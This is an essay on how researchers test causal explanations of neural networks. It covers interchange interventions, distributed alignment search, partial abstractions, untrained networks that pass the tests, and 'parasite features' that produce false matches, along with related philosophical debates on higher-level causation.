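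Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures result from ordinary growth. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. This qualification is serious, because someone who saw only the final neuron might reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated jobs.

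In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons by intervention in a model that sends each token to a few specialized blocks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Short descriptions of what neurons do were also enough to distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random ones with 95 percent accuracy.

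*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear function, nobody could follow an explanation that listed them all. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings also hold for unusual text, such as gibberish or attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

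Neurons can also look mixed because researchers describe them by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons add to the residual stream. In at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its function is the same in both contexts. A researcher who tested it only with questions about password cracking could mistake it for a John the Ripper neuron, just as one could mistake a transistor for a Donkey Kong transistor.

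A variable can be spread across many neurons even if each neuron has only one role. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented concepts related to the fact. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the neurons to be free of superposition but the residual stream to contain something like it, because more compression is needed there. If so, finding a variable in the residual stream could still require a rotation, even if every neuron that writes to the stream is free of superposition.

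Suppose that every neuron contributed to exactly one high-level variable. Each variable would then have its own group of neurons, and the abstraction could be constructive without a rotation. For the equality network's first layer, we would choose which 8 of the 16 neurons carry Left and leave the other 8 for Right. There are 12,870 ways to do this, whereas a rotation has 64 angles that can be adjusted continuously. A perfect score would be stronger evidence than one obtained with a rotation, because there would be far fewer ways to reach it by fitting.

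Removing one group would also disable one variable and leave the others intact, so lesion studies would be easier to interpret. The explanation would fit Chalmers's suggestion that each part of a computation have its own physical region, and Weiskopf's objection would no longer apply. The equality network doesn't seem to work this way, since no group of neurons that researchers tried matched the rotation. But the 2026 findings concern much larger models of a different type.

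Even if we decomposed a network into understandable parts, we would still have to find a higher-level description of what it does. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed at such a decomposition, now gives more attention to immediate safety work and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. The 6502 illustrates why finding a higher-level description is a separate task. Its designers gave its transistors definite jobs, but we couldn't learn from a complete list of those jobs where a game stores the number of lives. To find out, we could read the program, or change the memory cells one at a time and watch the screen.

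## A logic task: explanations that fit only part of the time

When researchers test a high-level description of a language model, the description's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is often well above chance but well below 1. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what to conclude about a hypothesis when 70 percent of interchange interventions succeed. The hypothesis may be mostly right, or it may be completely misleading about how the network works.

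A logic task shows how a misleading hypothesis can get such a score. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on rows of six symbols. Three facts about a row matter:

- A: the third and fifth symbols differ.
- B: the first and last symbols differ.
- C: the second and fourth symbols match.

The correct answer is "(A and B) or C", which is true if C holds or if A and B both hold. Each fact holds in about half of the rows. After training, the network answered 99.7 percent of test rows correctly.

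### Why a wrong hypothesis scores well

The first hypothesis was that some site in the network carries the final answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found the answer almost perfectly at the end of the row. It also found an earlier site, in layer 7, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78, but that site tracks only C.

Suppose A and B hold in the base row but C doesn't, so the answer is true. In the source row only B holds, so the answer is false. If the site carried the answer, copying it from the source would make the network answer false. But C is false in both rows, so the copied value is the same as the old one, and the network still answers true.

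To work out how often this happens, let D stand for "A and B". If the site carries only C, the network's output after a swap is "D in the base, or C in the source". The hypothesis predicts "D in the source, or C in the source". When D has the same value in both rows, the output and the prediction always agree. When D differs, they agree only if C holds in the source, which happens half the time.

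With independent facts that each hold half the time, D is true in a quarter of rows. Two random rows therefore share its value with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8, and the expected IIA is

5/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 13/16, or about 0.81.

The measured score is slightly lower, perhaps because the rotation didn't isolate C perfectly. A network that always answered true would score 0.625, so 0.78 is about 40 percent of the way from that score to a perfect one.

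The score also depends on which rows the experimenter uses. If D is true with probability p, the expected IIA is 1 − p(1 − p), which is never below 0.75. If A and B were each true in only one row out of ten, D would be true in 1 percent of rows, and the same wrong hypothesis would score 0.99.

Researchers have sometimes rejected a hypothesis because of a score in this range. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), they studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts that asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. The study compared four algorithms:

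| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Typical IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The researchers judged the last two algorithms inaccurate, which is reasonable for the whole set of prompts. But an average of 0.70 doesn't show whether the midpoint algorithm fails on all prompts or works for some. The researchers did test the first algorithm on different prompts, and a rotation trained with the bounds $5.49 and $8.49 worked equally well with $2.51 and $5.51.

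### Sorting the inputs

*Bucketing the Good Apples* presents a method for finding the inputs on which a hypothesis works. The researchers first leave out inputs that the network gets wrong, so that a failed swap is evidence against the hypothesis rather than a sign that the network got the task wrong. They then call two inputs consistent if swaps in both directions give the results the hypothesis predicts, and search for a large group in which at least 98 percent of pairs are consistent. Finding the largest such group would take too long, so they build groups step by step, starting from the inputs with the most consistent partners.

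*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used a stricter version, searching for the largest set of examples in which every swap succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because a single failed swap is enough to exclude an example from a set.

In the logic task, the method separated rows where D is false from rows where D is true. When D is false, the answer is the same as C, so a site that carries C also carries the answer. The hypothesis also scored well on rows where D is true, but only because the answer there is always true. It predicts that swaps within this group will change nothing, so even a site with no influence would pass. The failed swaps between the groups are more informative because they show that the site does not carry D.

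The researchers then added D to the high-level model. DAS located it almost perfectly at a later position in layer 7, and less well at an earlier site in layer 5. When they sorted the rows again using the earlier site, A was false throughout the main group, and a further search found A at that site. They had started with a hypothesis about only the final answer and recovered the intermediate steps. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", although both formulas give the same answer for every row. Searching for "A or C" and "B or C" would test this conclusion more directly.

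Selecting the inputs on which a hypothesis works guarantees a good score on those inputs. The researchers therefore trained two classifiers to predict which group a new row belongs to, one from the truth values of A, B and C and the other from features of the network's activations. Both could sort new rows, and they mostly agreed, so the groups aren't an accident of the sample.

Analyzing only correct answers also leaves out evidence about how the model makes mistakes. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the algorithm with both bounds still had an IIA of 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca was using much the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer.

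### Positions and languages

The researchers also applied the method to Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" They tested the hypothesis that the model works out the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from that position. If it does, swapping in the right activations from a source prompt should make the model name the person at the source's position.

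Only 24 percent of pairs were consistent. The hypothesis held when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last one, and usually failed for the six in between. If all positions are equally common, both questions concern those four positions in 16 percent of pairs, so these pairs probably account for most of the successes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by examining the positions one at a time.

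The third test looked at how Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, represents facts about cities. The researchers trained a rotation to find a subspace that carries a city's language but not its country, continent, coordinates or time zone. On new examples, the IIA was only 0.143. Sorting produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 0.98.

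These two high scores are much weaker evidence than they seem. Within the English-speaking group, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will be English after every swap, so even an empty subspace would pass the test. In Gemma, by contrast, a swap between the first and last positions should change the name, and it does. A partial abstraction, which holds for only some inputs, variables or interventions, is informative only if the high-level variable varies within the part where the abstraction holds. The researchers conclude that the Llama subspace represents language only weakly.

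### Combining models

If one hypothesis fits some inputs and another fits others, we can combine them. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS could find each number separately in the early layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of any other pair, but still only partly. The network may have reached different stages of the addition for different inputs.

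A combined model contains several smaller models and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. For example, one that adds three numbers might start with the first two if the first number is 3 or less, start with the last two if it is between 4 and 6, and otherwise add all three at once. The variables of the unused models stay blank.

One of the component models has the total as its only intermediate variable. It had perfect IIA in every layer because the swapped subspace was large enough to carry the whole answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial because it doesn't describe the steps that lead to the total. They measure the strength of a combined model by the share of inputs assigned to models other than the trivial one. Requiring a higher IIA generally means assigning more inputs to the trivial model, which reduces the combined model's strength.

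They also used a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When they required a perfect IIA, single hypotheses covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75 percent and another 88 percent. When they required an IIA of only 0.8, single hypotheses covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

The coverage figures are somewhat inflated, because the procedure scores swaps only between inputs in the same group. If two groups each contain half of the inputs, half of all possible swaps go untested. If each input had its own group, the only swap left would copy an input's activations into itself, which always succeeds. To explain anything, a combined model therefore needs a short rule for its groups, such as "the first number is 3 or less", but Pîslar and colleagues' search produces only lists of inputs.

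### Average error and worst-case error

IIA measures how often a hypothesis fails, but there are other ways to measure approximate abstraction. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern start with a distance between high-level states. For each allowed low-level intervention i, they compare the two routes from the consistency condition and take the largest distance:

error(L, H) = maximum over i of distance(τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)))

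H is an approximate abstraction of L within tolerance α if this error is at most α. When α = 0, the abstraction is exact.

They also define an average version, which weights each case by its probability, and one that measures how often the error exceeds a chosen limit. IIA is 1 minus an average error, if a wrong output counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0. For the hypothesis that the layer 7 site carries the answer, the expected average error is 0.19 and the worst-case error is 1. Making D rare brings the average close to 0 but leaves the worst case at 1.

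Always using the worst case can be unreasonably strict. Suppose we set a room to 70°F. One way to achieve the right mean energy is to superheat one corner and freeze the rest. A heater with a fan will practically never do this, so we shouldn't reject a model of room temperature because it fails in that case. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow us to weight each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be used to carry out the high-level one. They add that the purpose of an abstraction is often to exclude rare cases, as when we apply the ideal gas law only to gases at equilibrium.

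This defense works as long as the weights match the conditions in which people will use the model. An engineer knows roughly how heaters behave, but for a language model the weights usually come from the experimenter's dataset, which may be quite different from what users type.

Small errors in a low-level model can also become large after translation. If an alarm sounds at 3 and its sensor reads 2.99 instead of 3, an error of only 0.01 keeps the alarm silent when it should sound. So even when a low-level model closely approximates a system, an exact abstraction of that model can be badly wrong about the system.

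### Six planted failures

Méloux and colleagues tested whether such measures can tell right explanations from wrong ones. Their benchmark has ten simulated systems with known high-level models, including the gas, the Ising grid and the 6502 microprocessor. They made wrong explanations by altering each system or its model, then scored them with more than thirty measures. Some measures compare only outputs, while others compare how outputs respond to inputs, compare the information in internal states, or use interventions. Only measures based on causal abstraction reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones.

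They also planted six errors in small models. Each wrong model either gives the right output when nobody intervenes or fails only when someone disturbs a variable that the model leaves out.

| Error | True system | Wrong model | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | An unmapped food supply also affects the number of prey | Only the starting numbers of predators and prey matter | Missed |
| Backup path | y is 1 if m is 1, or if exactly one of two unmapped variables is 1 | y depends only on m | Missed |
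| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, y = m + 3 | m = 3x, y = (2/3)m + 3 | Missed |
| False intermediate cause | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Caught |
| Wrong rule for states that never occur | m is only ever 0 or 2, and the output changes when m reaches 2 | The output changes when m reaches 1 | Caught |
| Missing link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | Missed |

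IIA missed the first two errors because swapping the mapped variables leaves the unmapped ones alone. It missed the third because it compares only outputs. If we copy m from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, m is 10 in the system and 15 in the model, but y is 13 in both.

The last two results are surprising. An ordinary interchange intervention copies only values that occur in some run, so it can never set m to 1 and should miss the fifth error. It should catch the sixth error, because copying m changes y in the system but not in the model. Méloux and colleagues' version of IIA therefore seems to differ from the usual procedure. The first three misses don't depend on this difference.

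Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It averages the distance between the two routes over random interventions, and can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also disturbs the unmapped variables, which should have no effect if the high-level model is right. Without these disturbances, it failed to detect the first two errors. Only two of the larger systems in the benchmark have unmapped variables, so most of the evidence for this part of the measure comes from the small models.

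About 30 interventions were usually enough to detect a wrong explanation, but rare errors took more. Méloux and colleagues paired a transformer that ranks the numbers in a list with a model that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. In a list of 15 numbers, that happens one time in 15. Reaching 95 percent reliability took about 2.5 interventions for each number in the list.

If a hypothesis fails on a share p of interventions, n random interventions will all miss the error with probability (1 − p)^n. We therefore need about 3/p interventions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, regardless of the network's size. In the version of the logic task where D is true in 1 percent of rows, about 1 percent of swaps fail. Thirty random swaps would all succeed 74 percent of the time, and we would need about 300 for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. But someone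 who already suspects that D matters can choose pairs of rows in which it differs, and half of those swaps will fail.

### Autonomy by degrees

Exact abstraction implies conditional irrelevance, but high-level explanations can have some autonomy even when the abstraction is imperfect. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, rejects the choice between full autonomy and none. The motion of water molecules affects whether a kettle boils, but once we know the temperature, the exact motions hardly change the probability of boiling. For Robertson, this is enough for autonomy, even if the details still matter in a few cases.

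One of Robertson's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and we can predict its later position from its earlier one without tracking every cell. The prediction fails if the glider runs into debris, but we can restore an exact fit by adding the background condition that no debris is in the way. Whether such conditions are worth adding depends on our purpose. "Smoking causes cancer" is precise enough for health policy, but a doctor treating one patient may need to know about that patient's genes.

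Robertson also points out that low-level details can be irrelevant even when a high-level law gives only probabilities, if the remaining variation is truly random. The networks here don't meet that condition, because the weights, the input and the intervention together determine the score for each answer. Every exception to a high-level model therefore depends on some low-level detail that we could in principle find.

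A background condition can state where a good explanation applies, as the absence of debris does, but it can also hide a mistake in a bad one. The hypothesis that the layer 7 site carries the final answer becomes exact if we add the condition "D is false". But D is one of the inputs to the computation we are trying to explain, and the need to mention it shows that we chose the wrong variable. If we replace the answer with C, the hypothesis should hold whether D is true or false.

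Beckers and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as extraordinarily useful for understanding and manipulating real gases, although it is never quite true of them. Angela Potochnik argues that false assumptions can even contribute to understanding by making a causal pattern easier to see. Her argument supports using the gas law, because a more accurate law would be more complicated. But the hypothesis about the final answer has an alternative, "the site carries C", that is just as simple and more accurate, so her argument gives it little support.

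### Does proportionality favor higher levels?

Some philosophers defend higher-level causes by appealing to proportionality, the idea that a cause should include what makes a difference to the effect and nothing more. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. "It was red" seems a better explanation than "it was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

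Laura Franklin-Hall objects that this depends on which alternatives we list. If we consider only scarlet and cyan, the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so "scarlet" is perfectly proportional. Restricting the inputs in the logic task has the same effect. If we consider only rows in which D is false, "the site carries the answer" is as good an explanation as "the site carries C".

Thomas Blanchard replies that explanations should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome, and that moderately abstract explanations do this best. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is true but omits that crimson would also have made the pigeon peck and that green would not. This seems right to me for networks too, if we want to know what would happen outside the cases someone happened to choose.

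Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, accept that proportionality can be made precise but doubt that it supports autonomy. To measure proportionality, they add the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect, then divide the sum by the total uncertainty about both. A score of 0 means that cause and effect match one to one.

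We can apply this to the logic task when C is false, so the answer is just D. D scores a perfect 0 as a cause of the answer. The pair of separate facts, A and B, scores 0.59, because an answer of false leaves three possible combinations of them. But if the effect recorded which of A and B were true, the pair would score 0 and D would not. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that whether the higher-level cause is more proportional is an empirical matter and can vary with the effect.

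Christian List and Peter Menzies argued that higher-level causes usually take precedence over lower-level ones, because it rarely makes a difference how the higher-level causes are realized. Gebharter and Eronen reply that this condition is very easy to violate. For example, a mental state might lead to another with probability 0.70 when one brain state realizes it, and with probability 0.69 when another does. How the mental state is realized then makes a difference, and we should expect many such cases in something as complicated as a brain. But they also give an example in which the realization makes a difference and the higher-level cause is still slightly more proportional.

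They think specificity is a better guide to autonomy than proportionality. Specificity measures how much control a cause gives us over an effect. D and the pair of separate facts are equally specific causes of the answer, since either one fully determines it. In general, a high-level variable that depends only on the low-level state can't carry more information about an effect than that state. It carries the same amount if and only if conditional irrelevance holds.

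This is a serious objection for anyone who wants higher-level causes to have extra powers. It is less of a problem for Robertson's kind of autonomy, which requires only that we lose little by ignoring the details. If the two brain states are equally common, learning which one is present provides less than 0.0001 bits of information about whether the second mental state follows, compared with 1 bit from a coin toss. The details matter by a strict definition, but hardly anyone would need them.

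### Small errors everywhere or an exact fit somewhere

The brain-state example has a tiny error in every case, while the hypothesis about the final answer is exactly right in most cases and completely wrong in the rest. These two kinds of imperfect fit can have the same average error. Suppose a network outputs its confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1. One high-level model might be off by 0.19 after every swap, while another is exactly right after 81 percent of swaps and off by 1 after the others. Both have an average error of 0.19.

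The first model could be good enough for deciding whether the confidence is above one half, as long as the true value is usually near 0 or 1, but it would be useless for predicting the confidence to two decimal places. Low-level details make a limited difference everywhere, so the model's autonomy depends on how much precision we need.

The second model lets us ignore the remaining details completely in the cases it fits, but even its rough predictions may be wrong in other cases. We can rely on it only if we can tell which kind of case we are in. In the logic task this is easy, because we can work out D for both rows by reading them.

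Gemma is a harder case. Within the first three positions and the last one, swaps change the name the model gives, which is evidence that position is a cause there and not just a convenient summary. But a classifier that used only the position of the relevant statement selected a group with an IIA of 0.90, while one that used the model's internal features selected a group with an IIA of 0.98. So we would still have to look inside the network to know as reliably as possible when the high-level explanation applies.

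## Untrained networks that pass the test

When an explanation fits only some inputs, we can study its failures on the others. An explanation that fits perfectly but shouldn't is harder to notice. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether untrained language models with random weights implement a simple algorithm for choosing between two names. The models couldn't do the task, but the algorithm still reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent.

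The score depends on the alignment map, an invertible transformation applied to the activations before any swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations. Sutter and colleagues also allowed complicated nonlinear maps, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't forbid.

### Why almost any algorithm can fit

Sutter and colleagues prove that if we place no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

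- We can put all the possible inputs in a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images qualify.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one setting of the activations that clearly produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
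- The network does the task correctly.

The abstraction covers interchange interventions, so every swapped value comes from some run of the network.

These conditions aren't very demanding. Transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

To see how the proof works, suppose we want to show that a two-neuron layer carries Left, the variable for whether the left pair matches in the equality circuit. We number the inputs from 1 and re-describe the activations that input n produces as (n, n). We then declare that the first coordinate carries Left. In a sense it does, since the number identifies the input, and the input determines whether the left pair matches.

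Let input 1 have a match on the left and a mismatch on the right, and let input 2 have the reverse. The correct answer to both is no. If we copy the first coordinate from run 1 into run 2, we get (1, 2). No input has this description, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The circuit predicts yes, because both pairs now match, so we choose an unused setting of the activations that makes the rest of the network answer yes. For every other mixed description, we likewise choose an unused setting that produces the answer the circuit predicts. We never run out of settings, because the mixed descriptions form a list, while the settings that produce a given answer fill a continuous region, which contains more points than any list.

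Every swap now has the predicted effect, and the map is invertible. But the map works as a lookup table that already contains the circuit's answers. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is an extreme form of overfitting.

In this example, the fifth condition matters only when we run the network without a swap or swap an input with itself. For every other swap, the map supplies the right answer whether or not the network can do the task. This makes it less surprising that the experiments went further than the theorem by fitting algorithms to networks that fail at the task.

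### Fitting maps to untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and trained them the same way as a DAS rotation.

The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task. The scores for Left and Right fell in the third layer with rotations, as in the original DAS experiments, but were nearly perfect in every layer with the flexible maps. So the evidence about where the network stores the two relations depends on which maps we allow. In an untrained network, the most flexible map scored over 80 percent in the first layer, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. As the network trained, simpler maps also reached high scores.

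The rival algorithm, which stores the first object, still scored near 50 percent with the flexible maps. The cause seems to be the map's limited capacity. On its own training examples, the map never scored above 0.55 when there were 1,280,000 of them, but it scored above 0.99 when there were only 1,000. The network kept the objects distinct, since no two of the 1,280,000 inputs produced the same activations. But in the first layer, the closest states with the same values of Left and Right were about 20 times closer together than the closest states with different values. To recover the first object, a map would have to magnify the tiny differences between states that share those values.

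The language models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm uses its one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

Only the two larger models could do the task after training, and none of the four could before it. Yet the flexible map gave a perfect score for all four untrained models. The scores for the two smallest models were lower after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the needed information.

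They also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored nearly 100 percent at every stage. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The rotation's score stayed closer to the model's accuracy, though sometimes above it, so even a rotation may add something that the model lacks.

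A warning sign in these results is that the swap can correct the model's errors without changing the variable. Suppose the giver is the person named second in both the base sentence and the source sentence. The variable keeps its value, so the algorithm predicts the correct name for the base sentence. With an IIA of 100 percent, the model must give that name after the swap, even if it gave the wrong one before. The correction must therefore come from the map.

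Sutter and colleagues ran another test on small networks whose algorithm they had chosen themselves. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm first computes "the first and second pairs match" and "the second and third pairs match". The other computes "the second pair matches" and "the first or third pair matches". They trained some networks to use one algorithm and some to use the other, then tested both algorithms on each. These are the scores in the second layer:

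| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" steps | Two "and" steps | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Two "and" steps | One "or" step | about 0.75 | almost 1.00 |
| One "or" step | One "or" step | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| One "or" step | Two "and" steps | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

The rotations identified the right algorithm both times, but the flexible maps did not distinguish between the algorithms. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results for untrained networks, because the networks here do the task and we know how they do it.

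### Rocks, walls and networks

These results raise the same worry as Putnam's rock. The philosopher John Searle raised it after Putnam, arguing that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Both arguments assume that we can label physical states however we like.

Chalmers requires an implementation to get even its unused transitions right. The theorem meets this requirement because it covers swaps that put the network into states no input produces. The construction resembles his own example of a system with a clock and a dial. The dial keeps a record of how it was set, just as each layer keeps a record of the input, and the labels supply the rest of the match. Requiring many separate parts doesn't rule out untrained networks either, because the map creates the match instead of leaving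 it to chance.

The theorem is narrower in one respect than Putnam's and Searle's claims, because its fifth condition limits it to algorithms whose outputs agree with the network's. So we can learn something about what the network computes even from an unrestricted test, but not how the network computes it, which was the reason for looking beyond behavior.

All three conclusions we might draw from a causal abstraction then become too easy to reach. We can derive the algorithm's rules from the network and the map, but only in the way we derived the alarm's rule from two wires, where the map did all the adding and comparing. The variable counts as a cause by Woodward's minimal criterion, because changing the first coordinate in the example changes the answer. The algorithm also correctly predicts the effects of swaps, but only swaps that use a map we built to make those predictions true.

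### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches, even though rotations can't store a table of answers. A parasite feature combines two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs into groups and one that controls the output.

Their main example is a false rule of English by which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. It predicts "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule. Suppose we give such a model an extra neuron whose value is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. If the neuron has no connections to later layers, the model behaves exactly as before.

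Let the first coordinate be this neuron and the second be a direction that controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". Both subjects are singular, so the man's sentence might be at (−1, −0.5) and the woman's at (1, −0.5). If we swap one coordinate under any invertible linear map, the new state is

new = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction along which we measure the difference between the two runs, and w is the direction in which we change the base. For a rotation, r and w are the same. At 45 degrees, both are (0.71, 0.71). The man's sentence then moves by (1, 1) to (0, 0.5), and the model says "are". In the reverse swap, the woman's sentence moves to (0, −1.5), and the model says "is". Both results agree with the false rule, although the neuron for gender affects nothing in the model.

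A rotation in this plane can change the second coordinate by at most half of the difference in the first. If the second coordinate for singular subjects were −5 instead of −0.5, no rotation would change the verb. A general linear map is less constrained, because r and w may differ as long as r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3), the man's sentence moves from (−1, −5) to (1, 1), and the model outputs "are" again.

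Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They rotated the activations and then applied an invertible linear map, with no other restrictions, to just two of the rotated coordinates. This was enough to make gender control the verb in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Rotations alone had some effect but didn't produce a consistent match. Nobody would believe that gender controls the verb, so this explanation does little harm, but the second experiment involved a variable that researchers had seriously proposed.

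When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gets over 99 percent of such sums right, and an obvious hypothesis is that it has an internal variable for the carry. If so, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find the variable, but Sutter and colleagues seemed to find it with slightly more flexible maps, which had high accuracy on sums not used to train them.

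Several further checks suggest that this was a parasite feature. In the two-dimensional space the map had found, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. For comparison, Sutter and colleagues examined subject-verb agreement, which the model does use. In that case, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

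They also removed the two dimensions. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so it could evidently add without them. This evidence isn't conclusive. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the drop may not be due to chance, since removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.1 percent.

The most convincing check was to change the target. The same kind of map could make the carry raise or lower the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy, although a real carry changes the answer by 10. Since the method works equally well for effects we know to be false, its success with 10 is hardly evidence for a carry variable. Llama might still have one, perhaps in a form that no linear map can isolate.

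### An earlier dispute about illusions

Researchers had already argued about a similar case in 2023, when Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that also combines two directions. One varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it stays constant on ordinary inputs but would change the output if something moved it. Swapping activations along a direction between the two activates the dormant one, so the experimenter seems to have found a variable the network uses.

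In a reply, Wu, Geiger and others argued that such a direction can still be faithful to the network, because a real variable can also have a part that later layers don't use. For example, a network might write the same value to two neurons but use only the first. The direction (0.71, 0.71) would then carry a real variable, even though half of every change along it has no effect.

This reply seems right about that network, but it doesn't work for the example of gender and verbs. In the network with two copies, the neuron that drives the output already varies with the variable on ordinary inputs, but in the gender example, the direction that controls the verb doesn't vary with the subject's gender until we make the swap. Sutter and colleagues treat the 2023 illusions as a special case of parasite features, which don't require a dormant direction. The direction that controls the verb is active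 whenever the model distinguishes one key from several.

### Activations outside their usual range

Illusions of this kind are possible partly because a swap can produce activations that the network never has on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. Suppose the usual activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its center. With enough swaps of single coordinates, this happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in real models for three common intervention methods, including a version of DAS. For each method, activations after an intervention differed from ordinary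 ones by more than ordinary ones differ from each other.

Such a shift isn't always a problem. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. A shift that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate step, which matters if the claim is about that step. Grant and colleagues worry most about shifts that activate a hidden pathway, which may produce exactly the output that the hypothesis predicts or cause a change that the test doesn't measure.

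They propose training the map with an added penalty for moving activations away from their usual distribution. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. The penalty is a sensible precaution, but it can't remove the problem by itself. In the theorem's construction, we can choose the unused settings as close as we like to activations that some input produces, as long as that input clearly leads to the answer we want. A parasite feature can also move the activations to values that other inputs naturally produce.

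### One network, several algorithms

Even without these tricks, more than one algorithm may pass the test. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and others, 2025), which found that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

Some of this is harmless, such as when one algorithm leaves out detail that another includes. A network might also contain two mechanisms for the same task, and two algorithms could then each correctly describe a different part of it.

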